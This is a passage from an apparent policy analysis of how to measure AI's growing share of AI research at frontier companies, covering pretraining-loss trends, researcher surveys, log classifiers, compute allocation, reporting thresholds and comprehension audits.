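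Experiments also have to share chips with the AI agents doing the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing power for experiments, for running AI systems and for training new models as separate potential bottlenecks, alongside human labour. A company that assigns more of its chips to agents gets more ideas but has fewer chips left to test them. OpenAI's median researcher was already using more than $600 worth of agents a day in August, so running agents is a real cost.

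Recent experience somewhat supports the optimists. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

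But Anthropic's experience doesn't test the case Erdil and Barnett had in mind. Kwa estimates that computing power grows threefold a year, and by Greenblatt's rule that growth alone would make research about 1.6 times as fast. Computing power could become a bottleneck if its growth slowed while the number of AI researchers kept rising.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by measuring what research produces. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published one such measure, the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before further training such as reinforcement learning.

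In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability for each possible next word. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or 0.69. At 25%, the loss would be 1.39. The published figure is the average over many words and word fragments. A lower loss means better predictions.

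OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the results. Denain also co-wrote Epoch AI's task list. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

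This change is striking and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity, but it doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast, because loss barely reflected much of the earlier progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had little advantage in loss over GPT-4, which was almost three years older. In between, OpenAI had made its models far more capable, mostly through training after the pretraining stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The old rate of 0.022 a year is therefore a very low baseline, and almost any return to better pretraining would look like a dramatic acceleration.

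The measurements may also be slightly off. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the later models would look worse than they are. That could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the change of pace look sharper. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he adds that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

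Even if the acceleration is real, the loss record can't show what caused it. Larger training runs lower the loss no matter who designs them, and Raschka would like to see the results plotted against the computation used for training. Better training data also lowers the loss. In a small-scale study of models from 2019 to 2025, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found that better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for changes to the models. Because OpenAI's test uses code, the company could also have lowered the loss by adding more code to the training data, without improving its models as much in other subjects.

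In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a rival explanation for the bend in the curve that doesn't require automation. According to gw, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition. The date matches the bend almost exactly, and gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat".

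The timing supports gw, at least for the beginning of the acceleration. Outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs last three to four months, so a model released in March probably started training by December 2025, and the research behind it was older still. OpenAI's researchers still made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, so the agents can hardly have caused much of an improvement already under way in 2025. METR similarly concluded that factors other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

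Automation could explain more of the later improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, after several months in which OpenAI's agents worked more hours than its staff. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare chips. If loss keeps falling at the present rate through 2027, and computing power grows no faster than before, automated research becomes a much better explanation.

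Other companies' records could help too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, which also falls over time. Both Pachocki and Kaplan are interested in possibly using loss to limit how fast companies advance. Using it this way would make loss a less reliable measure of research, because companies would have a reason to manipulate it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite, because it would give that text a probability of zero.

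## What other data would be needed, and who could collect it?

A falling pretraining loss can show that a company's research is succeeding, but not which parts of the work AI did. Epoch AI's ratings cover those parts, but they rest on the judgment of three people. Denain, Kwon and Ho suggest surveys and usage records sorted by task, as well as a shared vocabulary. Companies could use the list's terms in model cards (the documents they publish alongside new models), and outside evaluators could use them in assessments such as METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026.

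Companies need agreed terms for effort, output and supervision as well as for tasks, which would prevent some misunderstandings. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human one measures effort, but Fortune reported that the agents produced more than three days of "research output" per human day. If that were true, OpenAI would be getting about four times as much research done as its staff could do alone, which the company never claimed. Agreed task names alone wouldn't have prevented this mistake.

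### Asking researchers about each task

In March, Anthropic surveyed its staff and asked for a single productivity figure, which can't show where the gains come from. OpenAI asked academic scientists more detailed questions in a survey for *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study published in November. The study covered 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT, 251 of whom answered the survey. They estimated that AI let them do work of the same quality about 1.9 times as fast, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese summary. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a report in China's main science newspaper, adds that without AI they would expect coding to take nearly three times as long and coming up with ideas twice as long. Applying Amdahl's law to AI research requires separate figures like these for different tasks.

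About 45% of respondents said that having to check or correct AI's answers limited its value. Survey questions about speed should therefore count the time spent checking and correcting.

Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the scientists' estimates, because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. METR's trial with software developers supports his doubts. Asking about separate tasks makes the answers easier to check, though it doesn't remove the bias. A company can time people with and without AI much more easily on one task than on a whole job.

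Chan and colleagues point out that staff may stop thinking of a task as part of their job once AI does it, so the gain disappears from surveys. A fixed list would help because it would keep the task in the survey.

Surveys can also show where work piles up between tasks. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research, and their backlog of untested hypotheses grew. An automation rating would not reveal this. Researchers at an AI company could report how many experiments are waiting for chips and how many results are waiting for a reviewer, which would show where the bottleneck is.

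### Sorting records without reading them

For its study of scientists, OpenAI used an automatic classifier to label each of more than half a million messages with a research activity, such as reading or data analysis. The researchers saw only the labels, not the messages or ChatGPT's replies.

Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2024, groups conversations without a preset list of activities. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts see only groups large enough to protect the privacy of the people in them. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies could classify their internal agent logs in a similar way.

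A fixed list is better for tracking change, but Clio could find work that nobody thought to list. A company could sort its records by Epoch AI's tasks, then run a system like Clio on the records that fit none of them. If supervising AI agents has become a large part of the job, it should show up in those records.

Both methods protect privacy but make errors hard to find. 许 notes that because OpenAI's team didn't read the messages, nobody could check the labels by hand. These errors matter most for rare activities. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agent sessions are about high-level planning, and a classifier recognizes 90 of them but also mislabels 2% of the other sessions as planning. It would report 288 planning sessions, nearly three times the true number, and more than two thirds of those would be about something else.

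Classifiers can also err in the other direction. Bick and colleagues found that chat-log measures are biased towards generic activities, so a classifier might label a discussion at an AI company about which experiment to scale up as technical help because it also contains code. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of agents' output at OpenAI, and either kind of error could change that fraction considerably.

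A company can ask its employees for permission to read a few hundred of their sessions, have the people who did the work label them, and publish how often the classifier agrees with those labels. OpenAI did not have this option with outside scientists.

Even when labels are correct, the share of scientists who use AI for a task can be much larger than that task's share of their requests. OpenAI reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. According to 智东西, three relevant messages during the study were enough to count, and the average scientist sent about 320 messages. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) gives ideas and hypotheses as 7% of ChatGPT requests. Scientists asked ChatGPT to propose a research question in only about 23% of the messages about ideas. In most of the others, they brought a question or an idea and asked for help with it.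 So perhaps one or two requests in a hundred asked ChatGPT to propose a research question, and that share is a better guide to who leads the research than the 68%.

Logs can also record supervision. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. If AI companies published this rate for each task on Epoch AI's list, researchers could learn something about how automated each task is, as well as how much AI is used for it.

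Google and Anthropic have also studied how scientists use their models, with quite different results. Reading and writing make up more than half of the average scientist's messages to OpenAI's tools. In Codreanu and colleagues' sample of 15 million Gemini interactions, data analysis and modelling made up 42% of scientific use and communication only 14%. In Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), data analysis made up about a third.

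Scientists may use the three products differently, but the studies also chose their scientists differently. OpenAI studied people who had signed up for a research plan, and so were already interested in AI. Google identified scientists by filtering out private and educational use, keeping occupations where research is common, and then applying a classifier for science. The studies also sorted the work into different categories. Using the same task list would remove this last difference, and OpenAI has shown that Epoch AI's six categories work for agent logs.

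### What companies could measure about themselves

Logs cover only work that involves AI. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics that also cover people, money and computing power. The table shows the five that would add most to a task list, with their judgments of how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive the results would be.

| Metric | What it adds to a task list | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
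|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | How much staff think AI speeds up each task | High | Low |
| Researchers' time | Hours per task, including time spent checking AI's work | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI's influence on the most important choices | Low to moderate | High |
| Distribution of computing power | How much goes to AI agents that do research | Moderate to high | High |
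| Capital share | How far spending has shifted from people to chips | High | Moderate |

Software would measure how researchers spend their time by sorting what is on their screens into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, prompting AI and reviewing its output. This would supply the weights that Epoch AI's list lacks. It would also show whether people had moved from doing research to supervising it, a shift that Chan and colleagues would consider strong evidence of automation.

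The software wouldn't record an idea someone has on a walk, or show that an hour of reviewing AI's code is more tiring than an hour of writing it. Staff may also object to their employer watching their screens, though publishing only medians for the whole research team would partly address this. OpenAI's November update on research acceleration included a section on how researchers divide their time, so at least one company already collects some data of this kind.

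High-stakes decisions include launching a large training run, dividing computing power between teams and releasing a model. After each one, the people responsible would report whether AI had drafted the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged. They would also report how crucial AI's part was and how they supervised it.

These questions would fill the biggest gap in the evidence. Outside tests haven't covered the choice of what to study and what to scale up, and token counts barely reflect it. Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as low to moderate, but also list it among the easiest starting points for a company that wants to track oversight. The second judgment seems more accurate, because a large training run presumably needs someone's approval anyway, and a few more questions on the form would take little time to answer. Honest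 answers may be harder to get, because researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and the answers would reveal a company's strategy to anyone who saw them.

A company's computing power goes to training, experiments, serving customers and running its own agents. If the agents' share grows faster than the customers' share, AI is probably doing more of the research. The comparison with customers is needed because a growing company uses more computing power for everything.

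Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, a doubling about every five weeks. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that the value of coding-agent use there, measured at customer prices, grew at a similar rate. But the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI also generated 13 times as much as before, so part of the increase reflects a company-wide change in habits rather than the automation of research.

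Data on computing power can also show whether a restriction slows research. In August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop and implies that the total fell by only about 2%. An outsider who saw only the Astra figure would have thought that this research had slowed sharply.

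Capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing power. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing power for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, a capital share of 80%. If it spends another $2 billion on computing power, the share rises to 83%, whether the money goes on running research agents or on a bigger training run. The figure is easy to produce because accountants already have the data, but it is of little use for tracking automation unless the company also reports what the computing power was for.

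### Who should collect the figures, and who should see them

Companies have to collect most of these figures because only they have the records, but they may have reasons to distort the results. Chan and colleagues mention that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that companies hire outside organisations to run surveys using a common method. METR's work at Anthropic this autumn came close to this, but it covered only one company, which redacted much of the evidence.

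For more sensitive figures, such as AI's role in major decisions, Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. But totals work badly with so few frontier companies. If the average for two companies is 30% and one knows its own figure is 20%, it can work out that the other's is 40%. With more companies, the average reveals less about each one but can hide the case that matters most. If AI leads 80% of the research at one company and 10% at each of four others, the average is only 24%.

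As a compromise, a government could see the full figures while the public sees only each company's trend, with the first year set to 100. This would hide the actual levels from rivals but still let everyone see a sudden acceleration.

Outsiders can do some of the work without any company's permission. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders use public sources to estimate how many researchers each company has and how much computing power it uses. Headcount is hard to interpret, though. AI may let a company manage with fewer researchers, but it also makes each one more productive, so the company may want to hire more until AI can do the whole job.

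### Should a number trigger action?

If a company promised to slow down or add safeguards when a measure reached a certain level, the share of automated tasks would be a poor measure to use. If AI led 59 of 60 tasks and the last one was the bottleneck, automating it would raise the share by less than two percentage points but, as Chan and colleagues note, could speed up research enormously. Most of the proposed metrics also register automation only after it has happened, when there may be less time to respond.

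Companies have set thresholds for AI's overall effect on their research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a "High" level for models that help as much as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with what researchers had in 2024. Bodkin and colleagues object that neither company has tied limits to the measures it publishes. For example, a rise from 26% to 60% in the share of research that Claude leads would not automatically trigger any action.

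Exact limits are hard to choose. Of the 25 AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 14 ranked automated AI R&D as a serious or primary risk, but researchers also doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. One existing threshold, a doubled pace of progress, is close to what people worry about, but Anthropic and METR could not settle whether it had been met. A limit on AI's share of new code would be easy to check, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already reached 75% without showing that they had crossed any dangerous line.

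An imprecise threshold could still be useful if crossing it leads to an investigation and not an immediate halt. A false alarm would then lead to some extra scrutiny instead of months of lost research. Combining measures would also help. Chan and colleagues would be concerned if AI played a larger part in high-stakes decisions while its work contained more defects, though either change alone could be harmless.

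Bodkin and colleagues would rather base the limit on what people understand than on how much AI does. They point out that work can count as "leads" on Epoch AI's scale even if the person who approves it doesn't understand it. They propose a comprehension audit, similar to the oral defence of a doctoral thesis. Independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training recipe, and question the people responsible without letting them use AI. The group passes if at least one member understands each key aspect.

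In the project to train a model on its own mistakes, the researchers would need to understand thoroughly how the new training code behaves and why they designed it that way. They would also need a good understanding of the results, including why they believe the higher score is real. They would not have to explain what had changed inside the model, because nobody in the field can reliably do that. If they failed, work on the method and any release that depended on it would stop until they fixed the problem. If they failed repeatedly, the team would lose its authority to release anything.

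Auditors would need to check only a sample of contributions. If the staff don't understand one contribution in ten, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of finding at least one that they don't understand. If they don't understand one in fifty, the chance is 33%. Audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss a single dangerous change.

Some evidence suggests that understanding is declining. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average. In their own analysis of leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but the code may also need fewer comments,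 or AI may now do some of the reviewing.

Audits would slow research, because people would have to spend time learning what their agents had done. That is partly the purpose, but a company that was the only one to adopt audits would fall behind its rivals. People could also have an AI coach them before an audit, although anyone who can answer an expert's questions unaided has presumably learned something. A harder problem is that understanding a piece of work doesn't make the work safe or wise. Audits also wouldn't measure the pace of research, so they could supplement the other measures but not replace them.

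### What laws and standards require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including for research. A company can comply without disclosing how much of its research AI does. The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose some information about the computing power used in training. It also requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to understand what those systems can and can't do, but it doesn't specify how well, and it applies to people who supervise a system in use, not to those who develop it.

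Voluntary standards don't supply the missing data. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors check that a company has management processes, but not whether its staff understand their work. Another standard, AEF-1, sets conditions for independent evaluations, such as access to the AI system and its documentation, but doesn't give evaluators access to the development process or the people involved.

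OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and promised to keep publishing even without a requirement. Fortune reported that Pachocki called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown on the same day. For now, a company can change its measures between reports, or stop publishing them just when automation starts to accelerate.
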